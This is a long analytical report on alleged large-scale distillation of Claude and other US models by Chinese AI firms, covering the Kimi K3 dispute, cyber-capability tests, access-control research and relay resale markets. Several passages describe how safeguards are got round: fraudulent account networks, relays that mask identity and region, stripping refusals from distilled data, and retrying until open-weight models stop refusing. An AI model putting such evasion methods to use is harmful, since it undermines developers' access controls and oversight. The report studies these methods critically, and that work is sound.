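Anthropic made the largest accusation, against Alibaba, in a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) puts the alleged total at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day for 45 days. Anthropic warned that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview. But the alleged campaign ended four days before Fable 5 came out, and only approved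 organisations could use Mythos Preview, so the answers presumably came from the weaker Claude models that anyone could buy access to.

No outsider has verified these counts. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank that favours a tougher line on distillation, labels them allegations by the provider in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with the accused companies and used the findings in its February post to argue for export controls on chips.

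Still, Anthropic is probably right about who was collecting Claude's outputs. It can see payment methods, network addresses and request metadata, and it says that other companies in the industry saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. But it cannot see what happened to the text afterwards, and some of it may never have become training data. US agencies later reported that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own software development.

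### How much text is that?

In February, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That is 7 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens he gives for Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, the stages that follow the first long pass over web text. At the same rate, Alibaba's exchanges would total 290 to 720 billion tokens.

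The assumption may be too generous. A coding agent resends the history of its work with every request, so many of the tokens in a long session are repeats. Customers also don't receive Claude's raw reasoning. But even if each exchange yielded only 1,000 tokens of new, visible text, the first three companies would still have had enough to matter: 16 billion tokens, nearly as much as Olmo 3's whole set.

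Buying it was also affordable. At $40 per million output tokens, the price of Fable 5.2, even 400 billion tokens would cost $16 million.

On Lambert's assumption, DeepSeek's share of 150,000 exchanges would make 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. He expected them to have a negligible effect on the company's next large model and guessed that a small team was running an experiment that most of the company didn't know about. That much data can still be useful for some purposes, since DeepSeek made its own student models with about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, but those models were small and learned from complete traces.

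Even the largest totals are small compared with pretraining. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained an earlier model on 15.5 trillion tokens, so 150 to 400 billion would be 1% to 3% of that. Text from Claude cannot have replaced pretraining, but it could have had a large effect afterwards, when a developer teaches the model to reason at length, call tools and complete programming tasks. Those are the skills Moonshot and MiniMax wanted.

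Lambert nonetheless doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training. Fitting a teacher's outputs into an existing training process is itself a research problem, and he thought the benefit would be hard to express in months gained on the leaders.

### Is distillation the "critical core"?

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory on what they called "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese companies. They named StepFun and Z.AI as well as the four companies that Anthropic had accused, and said that the six had together extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They also listed the models that each company had used. They concluded that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' development,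 not a supplement to it.

The agencies base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That reasoning is weak, because a company will collect millions of cheap answers even if they help only a little, and it will hide the collection if the seller bans it. Scale and sophistication therefore don't show how much worse the company's models would be without the answers.

The dates in the DeepSeek passage are a bigger problem. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but it released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025. The table shows when the listed teacher models were released.

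| Teacher on the agencies' list | Released | Before R1? | Within the stated period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
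| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names of OpenAI models. The second presumably means GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025.

DeepSeek's naming could partly explain this. The company kept its model names through several updates, including a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 in May and versions 3.1 and 3.2 of V3 later in the year. If the agencies meant all of these, each listed model's outputs could have helped train at least one of them, but the campaign would then have run well past mid-2025 and the stated period would be wrong. The passage on MiniMax has a similar flaw. It lists Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as a source of training data for M2, which MiniMax had released in October. Later M2 versions could have used it.

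So the list cannot explain the success of the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, but neither was a reasoning model, and GPT-4o was far behind R1 at competition maths. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is a far better candidate, but the agencies do not list it. It came out in 2024, and OpenAI hid its reasoning traces. R1-Zero came close to R1 at competition maths through RL alone, which also suggests that a teacher was not essential for that skill.

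The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's own report did exclude earlier research and experiments from that figure, but at GPT-4o's price of $10 per million output tokens, even 10 billion tokens of distilled data would have added only $100,000. The complaint makes more sense if the agencies mean what it would have cost DeepSeek to produce equally good data itself.

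The companies' published accounts of their training give a different picture from the "critical core". In an Interconnects conversation, Lambert described the training stages of several Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then reinforcement learning (RL) on text and images together. Z.AI's GLM-5 went through SFT, then three rounds of RL for reasoning, agentic work and general behaviour, respectively. Text from a rival's model would mostly enter during SFT.

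This evidence is limited because no company would advertise that it had broken a supplier's terms. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that a developer can publish its weights without disclosing the training data or the model's history. Reinforcement learning tasks can also come from a rival's model. Anthropic says some collectors wanted Claude to generate tens of thousands of them.

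How much distillation matters probably also differs between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that not every Chinese laboratory needs it, and that losing it would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for large technology companies with their own data. If Epoch AI's rough estimate of a several-fold saving in compute is right, distillation would be very useful to a company short of chips, but that doesn't make it the core of what these companies do.

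None of this makes the collection itself doubtful. The agencies may hold intelligence that they cannot publish. They were also careful to say only that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this means awareness, not direction. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

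### Kimi K3 and the missing weeks

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. K3 became the strongest open-weight model of its time. Six days after the announcement, Kratsios accused Moonshot on X of distilling Fable to develop K3, and said the government had information showing this. Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) reported the accusation. According to Quartz (2026), Kratsios also said Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models and had obtained restricted chips.

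Among other officials, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the distillation a heist, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* explains that the administration accepted small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development but objected to covert distillation on an industrial scale. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, however, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT.

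Moonshot's best-known reply came from an employee, Randy Xian. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his sarcastic post on X, which gave July 1 as the date of Fable's public release and July 15 as the date of K3's. Moonshot, he joked, had needed "JUST 15 DAYS" to train a new leading model. Outside experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless". They complained that officials had offered no justification, and argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright argument concerns whether distillation is theft and doesn't help establish whether Moonshot did it.

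Xian's dates omit the first release of Fable 5, on June 9. Anthropic withdrew the model on June 12 because of the US order on foreign nationals and brought it back around July 1. Moonshot could therefore have had access for about 18 days in total, the first of them 37 days before the announcement.

#### Were 18 days enough?

Three days in June were enough to collect the data. At the rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, a collector would have gathered 1.9 million exchanges in that time, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sets normally have around a million prompts. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model shows that a collector with accounts already in place can start within a day. Fable 5's safeguards against distillation could have reduced the amount collected by passing some requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

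Training is the harder part. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its pretraining must have been finished or nearly finished before Fable 5 existed. According to an outside reader's notes on the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot then fine-tuned the model with SFT, used RL to train nine specialist versions for different subjects and levels of effort, and merged their skills through on-policy distillation with the specialists as teachers. Fable's answers would have been most useful during SFT, but if Moonshot used answers from June there, it would have had to complete everything after it in about five weeks.

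Lambert concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher for K3, though it could help later models. A large effect does seem unlikely, but a smaller one is possible because a developer can fine-tune on a rival model's outputs, or take new practice problems from it, a few weeks before release.

In September the agencies repeated the claim in stronger terms, saying that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. They also name GPT-4o as a teacher for the earlier Kimi K2, which fits the dates. They don't say how much Fable data Moonshot took, on which days, or at what stage of training Moonshot used it. Their list of Moonshot's teachers also seems indiscriminate. It includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use, and GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

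K3 is much more likely to have been trained on outputs from older Claude models, a possibility Xian's joke doesn't address. According to Anthropic, by February Moonshot had collected 3.4 million exchanges with Claude on coding, agentic work and vision, and had begun trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Moonshot had this text months before K3's release, early enough to use it for fine-tuning.

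People also point out that K3 sometimes calls itself Claude. *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026), a personal blog post, says this happens 15% of the time. Lambert's explanation is that a model trained to predict a teacher's text also learns its characteristic phrases. If the figure is right, it suggests that K3 learned from text Claude wrote, but it cannot show which version of Claude wrote it, or whether Moonshot collected it directly or found it online.

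#### How close did K3 come to Fable 5?

K3 came close to Fable 5 on many general benchmarks but trailed it overall. The scores below are from Moonshot's model card, which the user DD54 reposted in *Kimi K3*. All are percentages except GDPval-AA, which is a chess-style rating. The last column shows Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
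| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert knowledge) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 49.8 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 20.9 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 59.0 |
| FrontierSWE (programming) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 66.7 |
| SWE-Marathon (long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 84.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 55.7 |
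| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work) | 1686 | 1747 | 1593 |

Leaving aside the vision tests, the card gives scores for both K3 and Fable 5 on 33 benchmarks. Fable 5 leads on 20 and K3 on 13.

Some of K3's wins were partly due to Anthropic's safeguards. On SWE-Marathon, Fable 5 handed over to a weaker model on 35% of the tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which K3 also won, the organisers marked 40% of Fable 5's tasks as downgraded. Moonshot also ran the models inside different agent programs depending on the test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*.

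K3 also scored slightly below Fable 5 on independent indexes. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, scored K3 at 57, about equal to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 at 60. On Epoch AI's broader index, K3 scored 158 and Fable 5 scored 163. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes the company as also admitting a "noticeable gap in user experience".

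These scores can't show where K3's abilities came from. Its ten-point deficit on Humanity's Last Exam fits the pattern in student models, which learn methods more easily than knowledge, but a smaller model trained entirely on its own data could have the same deficit.

K3's design is a simpler explanation for much of its improvement. It uses 104 billion parameters for each token, compared with 32 billion for Kimi K2. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report, says that changes to the architecture and training data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability. That figure is Moonshot's own, and the changes to the training data could include adding text from a rival. But a much larger and more efficient model should be much better than its predecessor even without training on Claude's outputs.

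#### Beijing's answer

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on July 27 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal basis, and pointed, as Xian had, to the very short time between the American and Chinese releases. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research. When the agencies published their advisory in September, an embassy spokesman called it a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

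The ministry is right that Americans learn from Chinese models, and Olmo 3 is a documented example, but the models it learned from had open weights. The American complaint is about fake accounts and hidden identities, which the ministry did not address. The ministry's argument from timing is a good response to the claim about Fable 5 and K3, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's February figures, which cover older models and a longer period.

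#### What could settle it?

Because K3's weights are public, anyone can question the model as often as they like and compare its writing with Claude's. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, found that language models leave recognisable traces in their text that remain detectable in distilled models. *DistDNA* (2026), which describes a similar method, warns that similar answers are not enough to prove that two models share training data. A false match is especially likely when the true source is not among the models compared. An investigator would have to distinguish Fable 5 from Opus 4.8 and from every earlier Claude model whose text Moonshot might have used.

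Records from inside the companies would be more convincing. Anthropic could compare the answers it sent to suspect accounts with Moonshot's training files, if Moonshot ever shared them. Moonshot could also release a version of K3 saved before June 9. If that version scored about as well as the finished model, Fable 5 would have contributed very little.

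## Can a withheld capability be rebuilt from permitted answers?

A student model can rebuild a withheld capability from permitted answers to some extent. A domain gate blocks answers on a subject such as hacking, but it allows answers that teach programming and reasoning, and a student model trained on those can use the same skills for hacking. It is uncertain how good at hacking this would make it. Kimi K3, whose developer allegedly collected millions of Claude's answers, is far weaker at hacking than the leading US models, but Anthropic's filters may have had little to do with that.

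### What a student inherits

Fixing a program and attacking it both require reading unfamiliar code, guessing how it will behave on odd input and testing the guess. A student model trained on answers about fixing programs practises all of this. Those answers don't cover the last part of an attack, but the student's developer may be able to supply it from public material or through reinforcement learning (RL).

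In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training on a safeguarded model's harmless answers recovered about 40% of a capability gap in one hazardous domain. The share rose with stronger teacher models and more training data, and it probably varies a lot between subjects. Student models learn methods more easily than facts, so blocking a domain should work better when the danger comes from specific knowledge found only in the blocked answers.

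The student doesn't inherit the teacher's filters, because those are classifiers that run separately from the teacher model. The student could learn to refuse requests if its training data included the teacher's refusals, but whoever collects the data can delete those, much as the Olmo 3 team deleted mentions of other developers.

The student's developer can add safeguards, but those in recent open-weight models have been weak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

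### How good was Kimi K3 at hacking?

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into an attack and gets credit for partial progress. The lowest levels include reproducing a crash, and the highest is running any code the attacker chooses on the target.

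The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2, in the table, is a Z.AI model that was the best open-weight model at hacking in June.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
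|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The institutes did not name the US models behind the 76.2% average, as Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the other nine averaged only about 15 steps, which brought its overall average to 17. The two best US models completed the attack six and seven times out of ten. Ten attempts is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of one third would succeed at most once in about a tenth of such tests. The ExploitBench result is stronger evidence, because bad luck is unlikely to explain zero full exploits in 41 tasks when the leaders managed 20.

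The network was also easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted way through. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if somebody directed it and gave it initial access.

The US models ran with their safeguards off so that the tests would measure their full ability, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities and overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the US models. For an attacker without approved access, K3 may have been the more useful model.

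### Why was it so far behind?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the gap. If Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general subjects, programming and agent work, and Anthropic's classifiers blocked advanced hacking, K3 would have learned those subjects but not the hacking. The institutes don't draw this conclusion. The Decoder cites the US models' high scores with safeguards off as support, but those models would have scored just as high if K3 had learned nothing from Claude.

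The dates don't fit well either. The exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot date from February or earlier. The big jump in hacking ability came in April, when AISI saw some of its largest gains so far from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Claude models Moonshot had queried were much worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, so their answers would have lacked the best exploits even without a filter. Fable 5 had the ability, but it came out too late to have contributed much to K3's training.

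Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, shows a similar pattern. CAISI found that it scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, compared with 89.8% for GPT-5. It trailed GPT-5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and by 15 and 33 points on two hacking benchmarks, CVE-Bench and Cybench. K2 Thinking came out in 2025, so the classifiers on Fable 5 cannot have caused its weakness at hacking. However, older models also refused some hacking requests, so a weaker version of The Decoder's explanation could still be true.

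K3's general scores may also overstate its ability, because developers can train towards well-known benchmarks and raise those scores by more than the underlying ability improves. Another article in The Decoder says that K3 also lagged far behind the leaders in maths. Companies don't withhold maths answers, so a domain gate can't explain that result. On the simulated network, a model may also get stuck because it can't sustain a long plan, however much it knows about hacking.

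The simplest explanation is that K3 was some months behind on everything, as open-weight models usually are at hacking, and that the April jump fell within those months. A modest delay would then produce a very large difference in scores.

#### Moonshot's experiment with its next model

On October 24, Moonshot announced a deliberate limit on the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had announced no such limit for the model's predecessor, K3. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

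Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as its later training grew. Moonshot traced this to two sources: security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the result with a version that had kept everything. It tested both versions on writing working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with up to three attempts at each.

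The version with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, which lacked that data, solved 81.0%. Removing the data doubled the failure rate, but the released model still solved most of the tasks and did better on them than K3.

Restraint probably doesn't explain K3's scores. Even an openly declared effort to hold back hacking skill lowered scores by less than 10 points, although Moonshot's internal benchmark and ExploitBench aren't directly comparable.

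The experiment also suggests that general coding skill contributes a lot to hacking ability, which would make domain gates less effective. But it doesn't show that coding skill alone was enough. K3.1 Pro seems to share K3's base model, which was presumably pretrained on a lot of text about security before Moonshot removed anything. Moonshot's RL mix had also included security tasks, so Maier overstates the case by writing that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack.

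Too little practice is a more plausible reason for K3's weakness. K3.1 Pro had substantially more RL, and Moonshot reports that it scored 81% on hard exploits only 14 weeks after K3's launch. If that is right, the company closed much of the gap quickly. Moonshot attributes the gain to training data and practice tasks, but by October it could also have been collecting Fable 5's permitted answers for more than three months. It has published nothing that would show how much each contributed.

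### Filtering answers or removing the ability

Anthropic's domain gate is a filter over a model that can write exploits. A developer could instead serve most users a version that can't. Training a separate model for each group of users would be enormously expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to get several versions out of one model.

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, borrow the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which each user gets only the access that a task requires. A language model's layers multiply their inputs by large matrices of weights. The researchers approximate such a matrix by a sum of simple pieces in a fixed order, and the operator chooses how many of them, *g*, the model may use for a given request:

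$$W(g)=\sum_{i=1}^{g} b_i a_i^{\top}$$

Here each *b<sub>i</sub>* is a column of weights and each *a<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup> a row. Lowering *g* reduces the number of computations the model can carry out, and raising it restores them. Extra training keeps the model coherent when pieces are missing. In a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, the team found settings for particular layers that lowered scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, while sparing other subjects. The team warns that persistent prompting or further training may bring the suppressed skills back.

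Vanagas and colleagues built their per-user version on the same mechanism and tested whether it removed knowledge or only hid it. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct answer from the model's internal state. A pure filter, which only hides knowledge, would make the model's answers worse but leave the probe as accurate as before. In biology and chemistry, the probe's accuracy fell almost as much as the model's. The gap between the two drops was 13% of what a pure filter would produce in biology and 7% in chemistry, which suggests removal rather than hiding. But some of the knowledge could still be read from the model's final layer, so the removal was incomplete.

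The researchers found no usable setting for cybersecurity, because every candidate worsened the model's general text prediction by more than their limit of 10%. This would be expected if hacking draws on the same computations as ordinary programming, but they did not identify the cause. Results from a 1.7-billion-parameter model also may not hold for one a thousand times larger.

#### Building the model in separable parts

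It may be easier to keep sensitive knowledge separate from the start. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology module always learns from the text, while the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. The operator can later switch the module off for users who shouldn't have that knowledge. One training run provides every combination of permissions, and in a test with five combinations it took a fifth as much compute as training five separate models.

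The researchers tested the method on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. It worked about as well as leaving a subject out of training, both before and after they tried to restore the missing subject by fine-tuning on roughly half a million tokens. They expect that fine-tuning on much more data would restore part of the ability, even in a model that had never been trained on the subject.

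A model trained without data on a subject still has some competence in it. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, the researchers trained a model without any stories on one topic. It learned enough from the other stories to predict stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model that was 65% of the way through its training. Children's stories overlap with each other more than virology overlaps with web text, and the effect of leaving out sensitive subjects grew with size in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Moonshot found a small effect in a model of about 3 trillion parameters, but this doesn't contradict the trend because Moonshot removed data only from the later stages of training.

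### What a whole-model gate leaks

Each arrangement leaves an outsider with different material for training a student.

| What the public can use | What permitted answers teach | What a jailbreak adds |
|---|---|---|
| The full model behind a filter | The full model's general skills | The restricted answers |
| A version without the capability | Nearly the same general skills | Little, because the model can't produce good restricted answers |
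| Only older models, under a whole-model gate | The older models' general skills | The older models' restricted answers |

Removing the capability mainly protects against mistakes by the filter. A classifier that misses one dangerous request in a thousand can still leak a useful number of examples to somebody who sends millions, while a model without the capability has no good examples to leak. But training on that model's answers builds general skills almost as well as training on the full model's, so a follower could still add the missing subject through its own data and RL. Neither filtering nor removal helps once an approved user copies out answers from the full version.

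Withholding an entire model also withholds its general skills. Nearly all of Fable 5's sessions run without a fallback, so their text could be used to train other models. But in the nine weeks before its release, the public could get no answers from any Mythos-class Claude model. Only finished work became public, such as repairs to software that Glasswing partners had examined. A published repair can show where a flaw was, but it doesn't include the steps the model took to find it.

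Withholding the model also keeps it from everyone who wanted it for ordinary programming. It doesn't stop people from training other models on the outputs of older models still sold, and those outputs can be good enough for most skills.

K3 is better evidence about a whole-model gate than about a domain gate, because for nearly all of K3's development, Anthropic's best hacking model either did not exist yet or was available only to approved organisations. The domain gate on Fable 5 has been seriously tested only since July, by models whose developers have had months to collect Fable 5's permitted answers. K3.1 Pro is one of the first of these models, and by Moonshot's own figures it is good at writing exploits.

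## How does resold access get round the restrictions?

A reseller opens accounts that the developer will accept, then passes other people's requests through them. The developer sees the reseller's account and location instead of the customer's, so limits based on identity or country stop working. Subject filters still work, because each request goes through the classifiers on the developer's servers. Resale therefore spreads access to whatever the public version of a model will answer. The market for that access is large and fairly open, but none of the investigations below documents a market in restricted tiers.

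### Who sells and who buys

The typical seller is a transfer station, a relay outside China that forwards requests to a US model. Customers in China connect their software to the relay and pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian describes a supply chain in which most businesses handle only one or two steps. Account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk, and other suppliers provide the foreign phone numbers and payment cards. The relay's operator pools the accounts and replaces the ones that developers close. The customers are programmers, students, professors, companies, and smaller resellers.

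These businesses make little effort to hide. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to US models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Most relays run the same free software, whose public project page lists 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen resell AI models, seven sell connections through home internet addresses, and two sell accounts.

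Those figures come from research by Team Cymru, a threat-intelligence company, reported in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026). The company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later raised the count to more than 80,000. The initial 10,867 were spread across 457 networks, none hosting more than about 11% of them, so no single hosting company could shut down much of the trade. A relay isn't necessarily a business, though. Qian says some developers build private ones to keep their data away from the sellers.

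Researchers also regularly buy resold access. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 92 projects that used language models through an API in papers from two leading 2024 conferences. Of these, 21 had used at least one unofficial service. The team went on to find 17 such services in 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the time the team finished writing.

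Besides transfer stations, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese AI companies use cloud providers and third-party aggregators, which sell access to many developers' models through one account and can hide data about the end user. The companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of programmers. When a developer blocks one route, the companies' systems automatically switch to another.

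Anthropic calls the largest resale arrangements "hydra clusters", which are networks of fraudulent accounts spread over its own API and several cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Closing an account achieves little, because another takes its place. Mixing the requests also makes it harder to count the ones meant for distillation.

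#### How much of the traffic is distillation?

Nobody outside the trade knows how much resold access is used for distillation. As SCSP notes, the existence of a relay doesn't prove that all its customers are distilling. Team Cymru measured traffic between 17 relays and Anthropic's API but could not read it. Over eight days, the relays sent about 81 GB and received about 1.4 GB back. Markovic writes that so much outgoing data could be consistent with large-scale automated querying.

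The 58 to 1 ratio of input to output fits ordinary programming just as well, since coding agents keep resending their history. Collecting answers to maths problems would produce the opposite pattern, with short questions and long replies. But collecting examples of agent work would produce the same ratio as programming, so the ratio can't distinguish between those two uses. At four bytes per token, 1.4 GB of plain text is 350 million tokens, under 2% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, but the 17 relays were a tiny part of the network.

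For *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40 accept cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rise in the days after a US company launches a new model, though Chainalysis concedes that it can't confirm why. The rise is weak evidence of distillation because programmers also want the newest model as soon as it comes out.

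### How can resellers undercut the official price?

Resellers usually charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, according to Qian. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is 14 cents, or a discount of 86%. Chinese developers call the business model "one fish, three meals", because the reseller makes money from the same customer in three ways.

First, resellers get access for less than the list price. They collect free trial credit, buy other people's unused allowances and exploit discounts for companies and universities. They also split flat-rate subscriptions among several customers. Anthropic's top individual plan costs $200 a month, and a heavy user can get through tokens that would cost far more at pay-per-token prices. If a reseller got $2,000 worth of tokens a month from one plan, each dollar's worth would cost the reseller 10 cents and sell for 14 cents.

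Some resold access is stolen. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, mentions stolen credit cards, reversed card payments and companies' unprotected support chatbots. Nobody has a good estimate of stolen access's share of the market.

The second way is to cheat the customer, by answering with a cheaper model or inflating the token count. Some of the extra tokens are accidental. Developers charge much less for text that an account has recently sent, and a relay that keeps switching accounts loses this discount.

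### The conversations are for sale too

The third way is to sell logs of what customers type and what the model replies, all of which passes through the operator's server. A buyer can train a student model on these logs without ever having had an account with the original model's developer or used a relay.

Logs of programming work could be better training data than answers to invented prompts. They contain real tasks, the commands the model ran, and the user's reactions when something didn't work. Relay customers supply the prompts for free, and these are often the hardest part to find. The logs would still lack Claude's raw reasoning.

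The extent of this trade is less clear. Qian reports that several Chinese developers describe cheap access as a way to attract customers and the logs as the real source of profit. Qian calls systematic harvesting and sale "unverified", but later in the same article writes that users' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets". The evidence fits "unverified" better. It consists mainly of a few public datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning outputs, and the origin of these datasets is unclear. The low prices don't prove that operators sell logs either, since split subscriptions, free credit and stolen cards could explain them.

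If the trade is large, developers will find it hard to stop. Bulk collection leaves a pattern of similar prompts across many accounts, but relay logs come from thousands of unconnected people doing their own work, so they may show no such pattern. The eventual buyer also never appears in the developer's records. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) calls buying other people's conversations "an elusive vector" compared with direct attacks.

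### Do buyers get the model they paid for?

Resold access often doesn't get round the restrictions, judging by the most detailed audit. Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services out of the 17 they had found. Qian mistakenly says they audited all 17. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each service, for 24 combinations in total.

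The team identified each model by sending it a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. In a trial on six endpoints whose true models the team knew, this fingerprinting was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest seller 3% of the time. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed. The table shows all of them, with the services labelled A, E and H as in the study.

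| Model on sale | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | An earlier version of the same model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason at length |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o, a larger model |
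| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5, a larger model |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model |

In four of the 11 cases, the match was unexpectedly a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered. Service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it could afford to supply a better model.

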